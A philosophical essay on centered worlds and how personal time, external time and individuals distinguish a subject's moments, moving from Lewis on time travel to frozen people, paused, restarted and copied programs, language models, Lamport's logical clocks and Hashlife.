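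The definition relies on some odd rules. Only Marty exists at moments of his personal time, and his hand has a personal time of its own. For Marty to have a hand at age ten, according to Kim and Sakon, he and the hand need only exist at the same external time. But the standing body also exists at that external time, so this rule alone would allow it to be part of ten-year-old Marty. The definition has to exclude it by appealing to size, which assumes we already know where ten-year-old Marty ends.

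Defining temporal parts by personal time may also be circular, since personal time was supposed to order a thing's stages, and those stages may be temporal parts themselves. Kim and Sakon avoid this by having personal time order the events inside a thing according to how they cause one another. They leave the notion of a moment in a thing's personal time undefined.

We can use the double index for centers even if we reject the definition. If a center includes both an external and a personal time, two stages get the same label only if they share both. The two Perrys then get different labels because they differ in age. The sufferer's stages also get different labels, since they differ in external time, even if we give them all the same personal time because she never changes.

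Personal time might not separate all of a subject's moments. In *Multilocation Without Time Travel*, Justin Mooney asks whether a material object could be wholly in two places at once without any time travel. Most thought experiments about multilocation send an object back to a time it has already lived through, so its two stages differ in personal time. The best reason Mooney finds for thinking that multilocation requires time travel is an analogy. An object that exists at two times needs some causal link between its earlier and later states, so perhaps an object in two places needs a causal link between the places. Such a link would have to run backward in time at some point or take no time at all, and Mooney counts both as time travel in a broad sense.

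Mooney thinks the analogy is good only if time is very like space and an object is wholly present at each time in its life, as it would be in each of the two places. People who believe in temporal parts reject the second condition, and people who think time really passes reject the first. Mooney thinks that if they accept that a thing can be in two places at once at all, they have no reason to insist that this requires time travel. Suppose they are right, and someone is in Rome and Sydney at noon, with no causal link that would make one of these stages later than the other. He might have reached the same point of his life in both places. The two stages would then have the same personal time and the same external time, and we would need the place to tell them apart.

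### Liao's recipe

Adding more coordinates seems unlikely to solve the problem, and Liao argues that it never will. If features can combine freely, then for any format that leaves out at least one feature, there is a possible world where two subjects differ only in a feature it leaves out. The format gives both subjects the same center, so a belief can't be true of one and false of the other. Liao restricts the argument to features that can vary independently. Nothing can be red without being colored, for instance, so a format doesn't need to list both.

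His own illustration starts from a format that combines Quine's with the standard triple by listing the individual, the place and the external time. This format distinguishes Perry from the ghost that shares his location, and Young Perry from Old Perry. But if a ghost travels back in time and occupies exactly the same place as its younger self, Young Ghost and Old Ghost share a center, because they are the same individual in the same place at the same external time.

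Personal time would separate these two ghosts. A format with an individual, a place and both times is therefore harder to refute than any that Liao discusses. To apply his recipe to it, we would need something like a ghost that is wholly present twice in one place, at one external time and at one point in its life, frightened in one stage and calm in the other. This is much harder to accept than a shopper who visits his younger self. Liao relies on there being enough possible worlds to include such cases, and he concedes that nobody has found it easy to state precisely which combinations of features are possible. The recipe shows that an incomplete list can't guarantee different centers for different positions, but it gives us less reason to expect this failure in cases anyone is likely to care about.

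### A complete list, or no list

One way to stop the recipe is to adopt the exhaustive set account, on which a center contains every independent feature that a possible individual could have. Two individuals then cannot differ in a feature that the center leaves out.

Liao points out that this account conflicts with Lewis's theory of properties. Lewis takes a property to be the set of all its possible instances, so redness is the set of all possible red things. If features are properties in this sense, we need possible individuals to define features, and features to define possible individuals. A defender of the account could reject Lewis's theory, look for a different notion of a feature, or accept that the account is circular but hold that it is still informative. Each option brings commitments that other users of centered worlds may not share.

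The changeless sufferer is also a problem for this account. All her stages feel the same, and in Liao's original world they have the same surroundings. If the list contains only qualities and relations that we could describe in general terms, it will be the same for every stage. We can tell the stages apart by adding the particular instant at which each occurs, but then only external time distinguishes them.

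Liao's first alternative to looking for features that identify a center is to replace the person in the triple with a person stage, though Liao doesn't define a stage. Young Perry and Old Perry are different stages, so they have different centers, and the sufferer has a different stage at each instant. The time coordinate then becomes redundant, because a stage occurs at only one external time and has only one personal time. Liao thinks this is no longer the account that users of the standard triple had in mind, and it also seems to commit them to temporal parts.

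His preferred version, the primitive identification account, takes a center to be just a possible individual. On Lewis's theory, any set of possible individuals is a property, including a set with only one member. So each individual has a property that nothing else has, that of belonging to the set containing only that individual. This guarantees that different individuals have different centers, though it doesn't explain what makes them different. Liao mentions that Andy Egan proposed something similar, but took as basic the predicaments that a lasting individual might be in, rather than the individuals themselves. Egan's version may suit someone who doesn't believe in temporal parts.

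Liao offers two defenses for leaving unexplained what distinguishes one center from another. First, we can still mention times and places to indicate which center we mean, as long as we don't treat them as what makes it that center. Second, we should expect something to be left unexplained, because the examples of self-locating belief showed that a person can know any number of descriptions without knowing which of them is true of himself.

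The one-to-one criterion gives this view some support. To say that *e* gives two stages the same value, we have to count them as two before we look at their external times. The same is true of *p* and personal times. When we judged that the standard triple fails to distinguish Young Perry from Old Perry, we were already relying on some way of telling them apart.

If stages are basic, external time and personal time are both properties of stages. "It is noon" is true of stages whose external time is noon, and "I am sixty" is true of stages whose personal time is sixty years. A subject can believe either or both, and neither kind of time has to identify the center. The choice between them can still affect how a subject should divide its credence or what it has reason to do.

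### What did Lewis think a center was?

Philosophers usually credit Lewis with treating centered worlds as triples of a world, a person and an external time. Liao argues that Lewis never held this view and that the primitive identification account fits his writings better, partly because it fits his other views. Lewis explained belief by self-ascribed properties, which for him are sets of possible individuals, so he didn't need centered worlds, though he was willing to translate his theory into them.

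Lewis's remarks on the subjects of belief suggest the same conclusion. In *On the Plurality of Worlds*, he says that a person's stages have systems of belief, and that the person has beliefs at a time by having a stage at that time with those beliefs. In *Individuation by acquaintance and by stipulation*, Lewis (1983) treats a subject's alternatives as possible individuals situated in worlds, not as worlds. Liao quotes a note from that paper saying, in effect, that centered worlds are little more than a way of presenting possible individuals.

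Other parts of the case are less secure. Liao gives weight to the fact that Lewis, a very systematic philosopher, never says what distinguishes one stage from another. Lewis may have thought no answer was possible, but he may also never have needed one. He also denied that describing persons as made up of stages reduced them to something more basic, a denial Liao attributes to doubts about what "more basic" means.

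Lewis's introduction of centered worlds may be better evidence than his silence. He considers replacing Quine's points with a pair consisting of a world and one of its inhabitants, and he doesn't add a time. Earlier in the same paper, he argued that the insomniac's time-slices do the wondering. If the inhabitant in the pair can be a slice, it already has its own time. Three years before that paper, Lewis wrote that a time traveler who talks to himself has two complete stages at the same time in different places, so he already recognized distinct stages that external time can't separate.

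## What happens when a subject is suspended, restarted or copied?

A subject's personal time can diverge from external time without time travel. A body can freeze and thaw. An operator can stop a program, store its state and restart it hours later, and can do this more than once or on several machines. In some of these cases, personal and external time diverge without any two moments having the same coordinate, while in others different moments share a coordinate, which is what caused trouble for the time-traveling shopper.

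### Frozen and slowed subjects

In the Marvel films, Captain America crashes in the Arctic in the 1940s, spends nearly seventy years encased in ice and wakes almost unchanged. Wasserman uses him to test Lewis's functional definition of personal time. Captain America's hair hardly grows in the ice and he forms no memories, so his personal time fits the usual regularities only if the seventy years take up almost none of it. His personal time then differs from external time, which for Lewis makes him a time traveler. But we would normally say he just lay there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that sleeping and waiting are not time travel, and being frozen seems to belong with them.

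Bernstein raises the same objection with a milder case. If she slowed her bodily processes so that she aged ten times more slowly than everyone else, she would have found an extremely effective anti-aging regimen. It would be odd to say that she was traveling in time, though Lewis's definition seems to imply that she was.

We can't solve the problem by ruling that people whose bodies are slowed never count as time travelers, because we want to count Wells's traveler as one. He sits awake in his machine throughout the journey and sees the world outside speed past. A passerby would see him in extreme slow motion. Wasserman notes that, depending on the details, he might look as frozen as Captain America.

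Wasserman's "causal distance" has trouble ruling out Captain America as a time traveler without also ruling out Wells's traveler. If a traveler vanishes in one century and appears in another, there are no stages in between, and the causal distance is zero. Captain America's body is in the ice the whole time, and each of its states depends on earlier ones, so perhaps his causal distance is the full seventy years. That would match external time, so he would not be a time traveler. But Wells's traveler is also present at every moment of his journey, so the same reasoning would apply to him.

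Lewis suggested a way to tell the two men apart in a letter to the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, dated 29 March 1977 and published in full by a University of Manchester project. He was replying to Bennett's expanded comments on a paper Lewis had presented in March 1976. Lewis wrote that freezing slows different processes to different degrees and leaves the fundamental atomic processes running at their usual rates, so he was unsure whether a frozen person's personal time differs from external time at all.

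In seventy years, a little under 1 percent of the carbon-14 in Captain America's frozen body would decay, just as it would in a body at room temperature. If Wells's machine instead slows every physical process, his traveler would lose less carbon-14 over thousands of years of external time than a body normally loses in a day. So if atomic processes set personal time, the traveler's personal time would differ from external time, but Captain America's would not.

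This sorts the time travelers correctly, but it makes personal time much less interesting as a coordinate for a center. If atomic processes measure personal time, it passes at the same rate as external time for everyone outside a time machine, even while they are frozen, so it is hardly an alternative to external time. For a center to record how far a subject has got in its own life, personal time has to be measured by larger processes, such as digestion or the forming of memories, which means accepting that almost none passes while the subject is frozen. Lewis's definition was meant for time travel and may not suit this purpose.

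### A ten-hour pause

In a letter that Bernstein quotes, Lewis says that personal time belongs to one definite person, or to a "person-like animal, robot, deity". We will therefore apply the concept to a program.

Suppose a program completes step 1,000 at noon. An operator saves its state and stops it, then reloads the state that evening, and the program runs step 1,001 at 10 p.m. If we use the step count as the program's personal time, its coordinates in external and personal time go from (noon, 1,000) to (10 p.m., 1,001), so it advances one step in personal time over ten hours of external time. What counts as a step depends on how we describe the machine, but any description will do for now.

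It is hard to see how to convert a count of a program's steps into hours. Gilmore takes Lewis's definition of personal time to compare a thing with typical members of its kind, so two hours of a person's digestion is as much as a human being typically digests in two hours. Human digestion has a typical pace, but a program may not, because the same program runs at different speeds on old and new computers.

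Pauses like this are easy to arrange with present-day language models. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* that each token a model produces, which is a word or piece of a word, comes from a separate computation. We could suspend the process after any token, between two turns of a conversation or, in principle, partway through a single token, for any length of time, without affecting what the model eventually wrote. A brain, however, has to keep up with the world around it, so if we could stop a cook's brain while a pan was on the stove, the pan would boil over.

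A suspended program can resume on a different machine. In an experiment described in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), an AI system began a two-stage task on a laptop and finished it on a desktop. On the laptop, it put four records into a standard form. A separate program then saved the result, noted which stage came next, paused the task and exported it. The desktop imported the task, checked the saved result and added up the records. According to the log, each stage ran once.

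Lewis's remark about atoms doesn't apply to this case. The atoms that keep moving in the ice are parts of Captain America. The laptop's and desktop's atoms also kept moving during the pause, but the task was transferred from one machine to the other, so it would be arbitrary to use either set of atoms to measure the program's personal time. The case for a real mismatch between personal and external time is therefore stronger for the program than for Captain America.

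Even so, the mismatch does not affect what the program can believe at its running steps. No two of those steps share a clock time or a step number, so by the one-to-one criterion we can convert either coordinate into the other. "It is 10 p.m." and "I am at step 1,001" are true at the same point in the program's life. A century-long pause would change only the conversion rule. The program may not know how long it was stopped, which raises the question of how it should divide its credence, but both formats can represent the possibilities it must consider.

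### Does a saved state believe anything?

So far we have left out the hours between noon and 10 p.m. Whether we need a center for them depends on whether the program believes anything while it is only a file on a disk.

The nearest human case is dreamless sleep. In *Time in the Dream*, Crowther and Soteriou (2017) argue that beliefs last through such sleep. Someone who believes that Aristotle died in 322 BC doesn't have to acquire the belief again each morning. Beliefs about the present can last too. If you fall asleep after lunch on a Sunday and wake half an hour later, you are not confused about what day it is, which suggests that you went on believing it was Sunday while you slept.

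Crowther and Soteriou discuss an example from the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy, in which a man falls asleep at 6:00 and wakes at 6:10. If he was expecting a phone call at 6:05, he may still believe at 6:05 that the phone will ring at 6:05. But he can't think of that moment as *now*, because he is not conscious of the present. On this view, a sleeper can think of the current day or year as "now", but not a moment during his sleep.

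Suppose that a saved program is like a sleeper in these respects, and that our program stopped at noon on a Sunday, believing that it was Sunday. If it resumes at 10 p.m. the same day, the belief stays true throughout the gap, so a single center could represent all ten hours. But if it doesn't resume until 10 p.m. on Monday, the stored belief is true for twelve hours and false for the next twenty-two. External time gives each moment of the gap a different center, so it can represent the change at midnight. The step count stays at 1,000 for all thirty-four hours, so it gives only one center, and a belief can't be both true and false at the same center.

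This is a version of the problem of the changeless sufferer and the candle that a careless operator could produce. A defender of the sufferer case could appeal to causation, since each of the sufferer's stages depends on the one before, and the same appeal would work here. If a fault had altered the file on Sunday evening, the altered file would still have been there on Monday. But then the disk's causal history orders the moments in the gap, and the step count, which was supposed to be the program's personal time, does not.

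Crowther and Soteriou's argument is less convincing for a saved program than for a sleeper. They infer that a sleeper's belief lasted through sleep, since the sleeper has it on waking and did not need to reacquire it. But in an example of Gilmore's, a man's personal time is scattered, with one hour in 2015 and the next in 2050. He arrives in 2050 with all his old beliefs and does not need to reacquire them, though he did not hold them in 2030, when he did not exist. A subject can therefore have a belief immediately on resuming without having had any beliefs in between.

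We have other evidence that a sleeper still has beliefs. His brain is active all night, a noise can wake him, and his beliefs affect what he does when it does. A program's saved file does nothing until somebody loads it. The file preserves everything the program needs to have its beliefs again, but a diary also preserves much of what its writer believed without believing any of it. On the other hand, it is natural to say that Captain America, while frozen in the ice, went on believing that the war was still being fought, and that at some point his belief became false. Perhaps this is only a convenient way of describing what he will think when he wakes.

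If the saved state has no beliefs, the step count has nothing to represent during the gap, so it doesn't matter that it can't tell those moments apart. External time still supplies a center for every moment of the gap if the program exists then, but the program has no beliefs at those centers. It might exist without living or thinking, as a tardigrade perhaps does when frozen or dried out. Tardigrades can survive both, and Gilmore leaves room for the view that such an animal is not alive in that state, so that its lifespan is interrupted. The philosopher Fred Feldman, whose objection Gilmore reports, holds that an organism in suspended animation has ceased to be alive without dying. If the program doesn't exist while it is a file, external time gives it no centers during the gap, since the standard triple needs an individual who is present at the time.

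### The same steps twice

A saved state can also be loaded more than once. *The Artificial Self* lists this among the ways AI minds differ from human ones. People can pause AI minds for arbitrary periods, copy them many times and roll them back to earlier states. As a result, experience, impact and memory, which usually go together in a human life, can occur without one another.

Suppose an operator saves our program after step 500. The program then runs steps 501 to 1,000 between 10 and 11 a.m., sending an email at step 700. The operator dislikes the result, loads the saved state and runs the same steps again between 3 and 4 p.m. Step 700 therefore occurs twice, at 10:24 a.m. and 3:24 p.m. Loading the saved state does not recall the morning's email, but the program that restarts at 3 p.m. has no memory of sending it.

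Researchers do something similar when they test AI agents. In the benchmark *SecondChance* (2026), an agent takes over from a checkpoint saved just after an error. Each attempt starts from a fresh restoration, and the agent may act only after the restored outputs, database values and other records pass a series of checks. The attempts can then diverge, because the simulated user responds to what the agent does this time instead of repeating earlier replies. Even replaying a finished attempt can give a different result, for example if one of its commands depends on the network.

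If we treat the morning and afternoon runs as one subject, the step count doesn't distinguish them. Both occurrences of step 700 have the same world, individual and step number, so they share a center. Yet "it is afternoon" is true only at the second. If the network was down in the morning and working in the afternoon, "I am connected" is also true only at the second. External time does distinguish the two occurrences, since one is at 10:24 and the other at 3:24.

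To avoid giving two steps the same number, a defender of the step count might number the afternoon steps from 1,001 to 1,500, because the machine had already completed 1,000 steps. But this counts the machine's work and puts the program's life in the wrong order. The afternoon's step 501 depends on the state saved after step 500, and the afternoon run would have started the same way even if the morning's step 1,000 had turned out differently. Lewis refused to join Sam's last stages to Fred's first ones for this reason, even though they matched perfectly. The end of the morning run and the start of the afternoon run don't even match, because the program goes back to remembering only 500 steps.

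### Two copies at once

Now suppose the operator loads the saved state on two computers at 2 p.m. and runs both at the same speed, so that the copies are at the same step throughout the afternoon. One may be talking to a customer in Rome and the other to a customer in Sydney. If the copies are one subject, their simultaneous steps have the same external time and the same personal time, so even a center containing both times would not distinguish them. Mooney's case of a person in two places at once required adding a place to the center, and these copies would require something similar, such as the machine each is running on.

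Suppose two copies are both at step 500 at 2 p.m., and from then on one completes 200 steps an hour and the other 100. At 3 p.m. the fast copy is at step 700 and the slow one is at step 600. The slow copy reaches step 700 at 4 p.m., when the fast one is at step 900. External time alone can't distinguish the two copies at 3 p.m., and the step count alone can't distinguish their two occurrences of step 700. The two coordinates together can, because after 2 p.m. the copies never share both a clock time and a step number. The double index is therefore useful even without time travel.

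We could also count two subjects in each of these cases. The individual in the triple then distinguishes the runs, and either personal or external time distinguishes the moments within each run. The table shows both ways of counting, and for programs "personal time" means the step count. In the pause case, counting two subjects means treating the program as a new subject when it resumes. In the return to the past, it means treating the young visitor and the old one as different people.

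| Case | What separates the moments if there is one subject | What separates them if there are two |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, running steps only | Either time | Either time |
| Pause, if the saved state has beliefs | External time | External time |
| Restart from a saved state | External time | The subject |
| Two copies at the same speed | Neither time, but the machine would | The subject |
| Two copies at different speeds | Both times together | The subject |
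| Return to one's own past | Personal time | The subject |

The results for the pause do not depend on a theory of personal identity. All the moments in the gap belong to the same saved state, so even if a new subject appears at 10 p.m., its appearance does not distinguish 5 p.m. on Sunday from 5 p.m. on Monday. In the other cases, which coordinate is needed depends on the theory of identity, although everyone can agree on what happened, including which steps ran, when they ran and which earlier states they depended on.

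### One subject or two?

There is no agreed way to count subjects when they are AI systems. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability, discusses whether seventeen instances of Anthropic's model Claude are one agent or seventeen. It also describes several ways to copy an AI. One can copy only the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, or also copy the instructions it was given, or also include its whole conversation so far. Only the last resembles loading our program's saved state. A copy of the weights alone would start with no memory of the first 500 steps.

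Shanahan considers several things that a language model's "I" might refer to, including the trained model, the process running it, and the instance in one conversation. He thinks we shouldn't insist on one, because we can move between them as the context requires. When a model says "I am still learning", it can't mean the instance in this conversation, which won't learn from the conversation in time. But if a user objects that the model claimed to feel happiness a few minutes ago, and the claim came from another window, the model could reasonably deny having said so.

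This flexibility is harmless in conversation, but a center has to contain one individual. If that individual is the trained model, then a single subject is in thousands of conversations at once, many of which may have reached the same number of tokens. "I have just claimed to feel happiness" could be true in one window and false in another, with no difference in personal or external time to distinguish them. Two moments that share every coordinate, the bottom of the scale for the standard triple, would then be common.

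The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that when we use a language model, we are talking to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. The post *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasts even though no single computer has to hold it. The conversation passes from one piece of hardware to the next, forming what Chalmers calls a thread.

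The idea of a thread explains well why the task that moved from the laptop to the desktop might involve one subject, but it is less clear what to say when a thread forks. According to the post, Jonathan Birch rejects Chalmers's approach and associates it with the views of Derek Parfit. Parfit held that what matters in survival is a kind of psychological continuity, and that one person could be continuous in this way with two later people. Our program after step 500 is related in the same way to both the morning and the afternoon run. But the two runs can't both be *identical* to it if they are different from each other, so we can't count subjects by continuity alone.

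Lewis's own test requires each stage of a person to depend on the stages just before it in personal time. The traveling shopper passes as one person, even with the return to the past. But the restarted program fails the test, read strictly, if we put both runs in one collection and use the step count as its time. The afternoon's step 700 then has two steps numbered 699 just before it and depends on only one of them. Each run passes if we take it separately and join it to the first 500 steps.

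On this reading there are two subjects, which share their first 500 steps, and each has its own personal time with no repeated numbers. A defender of personal time could welcome this, since the step count failed only in cases that assumed a single subject. But it creates the opposite problem for the triple, because step 300 happened once and now has two centers, one for each subject. If the program thought at step 300 "I will be running at 3:30 p.m.", that single thought would be true of the subject who runs in the afternoon and false of the one who stops at 11 a.m.

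The operator could avoid some of this by never letting a state continue twice. In the laptop experiment, the original copy of the task would not restart once it had been exported.

Someone who takes stages as basic and uses a stage as the center can separate all these moments without first deciding how many subjects there are. But whether some of the stages' beliefs are true still depends on how many there are. At 3:24 p.m., as the program is about to send its email, "somebody has already sent this" is true on every theory, but "I have already sent this" is true only if the two runs are one subject.

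## How can a computation's own time be counted?

So far we have counted a program's steps without defining a step. This mattered little for one program on one machine, because any reasonable count goes up as the program runs, and the counts differ only in how finely they divide the run. The definition matters when we compare runs on different machines, or ask whether one part of a run is longer than another. Also, on some machines the steps have no single order, and some algorithms skip steps.

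### Cycles, instructions and simulated seconds

Suppose a program simulates a person living in a house. We could count its time in processor cycles, instructions or updates. A processor cycle, the smallest of these units, is one tick of the electronic signal that paces the chip. An instruction is a basic operation, such as adding two numbers, and may take several cycles. An update, which is much larger, takes the whole simulated house and the person in it from one state to the next, and moves simulated time forward by a fixed amount. If that amount is a thousandth of a second, 1,000 updates make one simulated second.

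Suppose the program runs on two machines whose chips both run at 3 million cycles a second. The first needs 1 million instructions for each simulated second, at six cycles per instruction. The second has simpler instructions, so it needs 3 million of them, but each takes only one cycle.

| Cost of one simulated second | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1 million | 3 million |
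| Processor cycles | 6 million | 3 million |
| External time | 2 seconds | 1 second |
| Updates | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If we measured the person's own time in instructions, moving the program to the second machine would make every day of his life three times as long, and if we measured it in cycles, the move would make every day half as long. But he goes through the same states on both machines, and his beard grows by the same amount between breakfast and lunch. Lewis defines personal time functionally, as the coordinates that fit such regularities. Only updates and simulated seconds fit them equally well on both machines.

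Counting instructions is a poor way to measure a program's own time, even if the program never moves. In Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a simulated Copy of a man named Paul Durham runs seventeen times slower than a real brain. The software computes fine detail only for what the Copy is looking at. Angry with the original Durham, who pays for the computing, the Copy takes a long hot shower because moving water is expensive to simulate. If instructions measured his time, twenty minutes in the shower would be longer than twenty minutes in an armchair, though each takes five hours and forty minutes by the clocks outside.

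*Pausing a Real-time Simulation*, a short note for programmers, relates simulated time to external time by an equation:

*t* = *d* + *n*Δ*t*

Simulated time is *n*Δ*t*, where *n* is the number of updates and Δ*t* is the simulated time that each update adds. It leaves out any external time during which the simulation is paused. A timer outside the simulation controls when each update happens, so it can run everything at double speed while the simulation goes through the same succession of states. Doubling the speeds of things *inside* the simulation would change those states, because a simulated car would then travel twice as far in each update.

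Counting updates and counting simulated seconds can also give different amounts of time. If the programmer halves Δ*t* to get a more accurate result, each simulated second takes 2,000 updates instead of 1,000, and it would be odd to conclude that the person now lives twice as long. Counting simulated seconds avoids this problem, but the value of Δ*t* can't by itself settle how many seconds pass. The programmer could double it and halve every speed and rate of growth, and the machine would run through the same states as before. The original 1,000 updates count as one second rather than two because in that time the simulated clocks tick once and the simulated stomach digests as much as a human stomach does in a second.

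The processes in a simulated human body have a typical pace. Where a simulation contains familiar processes like these, simulated seconds are the best measure of the subject's personal time. A program that sorts records or sends emails simulates no such processes, so we can only count its steps, at whatever level of description we choose.

### Two processors and one message

Even with an agreed unit, we can count a computation's steps only if they come one after another. But many computers have several processors working at once, and programs often run on many computers. Leslie Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, pointed out that in such a system we sometimes can't say which of two events came first. He defined an order of events that doesn't rely on physical clocks.

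Each process in the system is a sequence of events, and an event can be a single instruction or a whole subprogram, depending on what we want to describe. One event *happened before* another if it comes earlier in the same process, or if it is the sending of a message and the other is its receipt. Also, if *a* happened before *b* and *b* before *c*, then *a* happened before *c*. In effect, one event happened before another if it could have affected the other. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other.

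Suppose processor P has three events, *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, and processor Q has *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃. P sends a message at *p*₂, and Q receives it at *q*₂. Then *p*₁ and *p*₂ happened before *q*₂ and *q*₃. This orders four of the nine pairs that have one event on each processor. The other five are concurrent, meaning that neither event happened before the other. These are the pairs that include *q*₁, *p*₃ or both.

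Lamport's logical clocks number the events. Each processor keeps a counter and raises it between events. Each message carries the value of the sender's counter, and the receiver raises its own counter above that value if necessary. If both counters go up by one at a time, P's events get the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and Q's first event gets 1. The message carries the number 2, so *q*₂ gets 3 and *q*₃ gets 4.

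These numbers never put an effect before its cause, but they also suggest an order where there is none. The number of *q*₁ is lower than that of *p*₂, though neither happened before the other. And since *p*₁ and *q*₁ both have the number 1, we need a rule for ties before we can line up all six events. Lamport lets us choose any fixed ranking of the processors. We could also let Q's counter go up by ten each time, which obeys the rules just as well. Each choice gives the events different places in the line:

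| Choice | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *q*₁ | *q*₂ | *q*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties go to P | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Ties go to Q | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Q counts in tens | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The steps can be put in a single line in ten different ways. Depending on the line, *q*₁ can be the first, second or fourth step, and nothing in the computation favors one answer. Lamport notes that the events themselves uniquely determine only the partial order, which leaves some pairs unordered. A single step count also needs a convention for ordering those pairs.

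This matters if one subject's mind runs on both processors. Suppose the subject begins to see a flash at *p*₃ and stops hearing a bell at *q*₁. It saw the flash while it could still hear the bell if *p*₃ came first, but the partial order doesn't specify whether it did. We could replace the single step count in the center with one count for each processor, such as "three steps done on P and none on Q". This removes the arbitrary numbering, but it doesn't determine whether the subject was ever in that position.

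A wall clock could show which of two events came first even when the subject's own processing does not order them, but the subject could not learn that order from the two events alone. Lamport describes a case where this gap would matter to people. Someone makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who makes a request on a second computer. The system may give the friend's request the lower number, because the phone call was not one of its messages. Lamport also observes that without physical time we can't distinguish a process that has failed from one that is only pausing.

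External time can't always settle the order of events on different processors. In a later note on the paper, Lamport traced the idea to special relativity, in which observers can disagree about the order of two events unless one could have affected the other. Light takes a thousandth of a second to travel between two processors 300 kilometers apart, so observers can disagree about the order of events on them that are less than a thousandth of a second apart.

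### A language model's present

A language model runs its input through all its layers once for each token, and each run is a forward pass. The model's present could be taken to be one forward pass, or the token that goes with it. Jonathan Birch argues that successive passes are linked only by the transcript and their use of the same model, which is too little psychological connection for any lasting subject to span them. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) responds to his view. If Birch is right, and a single pass could be a subject, then a token number would distinguish one brief subject from the next rather than different moments in the life of one subject.

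Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the transcript passes from token to token. At each layer the model stores information about every token it has processed, and later passes retrieve it, which links them to the earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, a model far smaller than the leading ones, a prediction that uses information from 100 earlier tokens draws on 64,000 of these links, each carrying 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin say the links run through "token-time", the order of the tokens in a conversation. Birch could answer that anyone with the transcript and the model could recompute all the stored information, so it adds nothing to what he had already allowed. But on a causal account, personal time depends on how each state actually came about, and in an ordinary conversation that was through these links.

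Under Lamport's relation, token-time is not a complete order either. All the tokens of a prompt are available when a model starts reading it, so its first layers can work on the fifth token before its last layers have finished with the fourth. Neither piece of work affects the other, so they are concurrent, and the work of reading the prompt has only a partial order. When the model writes a reply, its passes come strictly one after another, because the fifth token doesn't exist until the last layer has finished with the fourth.

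The present might also be longer than one step. In *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2026) consider agents built from a language model with tools and an external memory. They distinguish single steps, such as a call to the model or a search of its memory, from longer windows of several steps. Suppose an agent's name is active in the first step of a window, its role in the second and its safety rules in the third. All three have been active within the window, but never at the same step. Perrier and Bennett describe two principles from Bennett's earlier work. "Chord" requires all the ingredients of a conscious moment to be active together at a single step, while "Arpeggio" allows some conscious moments whose ingredients are spread across the window.

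If Arpeggio is true, a center that marks a single step may be too fine to represent a conscious moment. Perrier and Bennett don't decide between the principles, since nobody can directly observe when an agent has a conscious moment, if it ever does. Their definitions also assume that an agent's steps form one numbered sequence. If an agent runs on several processors, the numbering we choose may affect whether two ingredients count as active "at a single step".

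### Hashlife

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in 1970, is a simulated world made of a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A living cell with two or three living neighbors stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbors comes alive, and every other cell is dead in the next generation. The obvious program applies this rule to the whole grid repeatedly, so the generation number is a perfect step count.

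Gosper (1984), in *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces*, described a much faster method, now called Hashlife. It relies on the fact that no influence in Life can travel faster than one cell per generation, so cells outside a square block can't affect the block's center for a while. An 8×8 block alone determines the state of its central 4×4 square two generations later, and a 256×256 block alone determines the state of its central 128×128 square 64 generations later.

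Life patterns also repeat often. Hashlife keeps one record of each distinct block and adds the future of the block's center once it has computed it. When the same block appears again, at any place or generation, the program looks up the answer. Tomas Rokicki, who explained the method in Dr. Dobb's in 2006, used it to run a steadily growing pattern for a trillion generations in less than a second, far less time than his computer would have needed to count to a trillion. The final population was over a sextillion cells.

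The simulation doesn't advance evenly. Gosper considered displaying each result on a screen as soon as the program found it, but reported that the picture was incomprehensible. Time ran at different speeds in different places and seemed to run backward in some. A moving pattern could disappear for a long while and then reappear in several places at once. He instead let the viewer request a particular region at a particular generation, and the program computed whatever that required. The machine may never hold all of generation 1,000 at one time, even though that generation is a definite state of the Life world.

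People have built working computers out of Life patterns, so if a program can simulate a person, some Life pattern can. Suppose a woman lives in a sealed room in such a world, and the room goes through the same states on Monday and Thursday of the simulated week while the world outside changes. Hashlife may compute those states once, for Monday, and look up the result for Thursday. Her belief that it is Monday is true on Monday and false on Thursday, so a center has to distinguish the two days, which simulated time does easily.

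Whether external time separates her Monday from her Thursday depends on how we interpret the lookup. If the lookup gives her a life on Thursday, she has that life at a later external time than Monday's, though the lookup delivers only the final state of the stretch. If instead the original computation serves for both days, her Monday and her Thursday share an external time. This would be the reverse of the restarted program, whose step 700 happened at two external times. We might also say that she has no life on Thursday, only a final state in which she seems to remember one.

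In practice, the skipping would probably be modest. In *The Dust Theory*, a page answering readers' questions about his novel, Egan doubts that Hashlife would help much with a simulated human body. The method speeds up repetitive patterns but is unlikely to speed up patterns that carry out complex computations.

### What could a simulated subject notice?

In *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, the computer scientist John Regehr asks whether simulated people could notice such shortcuts. He begins with compilers, which rewrite programs to make them faster, for instance by not applying the rules to empty regions. If the compiler works correctly, the simulated people can't notice the difference. Regehr thinks the same is true of Hashlife, because it doesn't change the rules of their universe.

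The reasoning is sound about what a simulated person could notice. To notice something, the person would have to think, say or remember something different because of it. A correct shortcut gives exactly the same states as the slow method, so every thought and memory in them is the same. Wolpert (2024) similarly remarks in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* that if a computer simulated our universe, including us, the simulation would lag behind the original, but the people in it could not detect the delay by any experiment.

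Shortcuts may still affect what a subject experiences. If a program skipped an hour of someone's life and produced her state at the end of it, she would remember the hour and notice nothing wrong, whether or not she had lived through it. Regehr gives the example of a simulated universe that provably runs down to a known final state. A program could replace the first state with the last in a single step, which he thinks differs from Hashlife only in degree.

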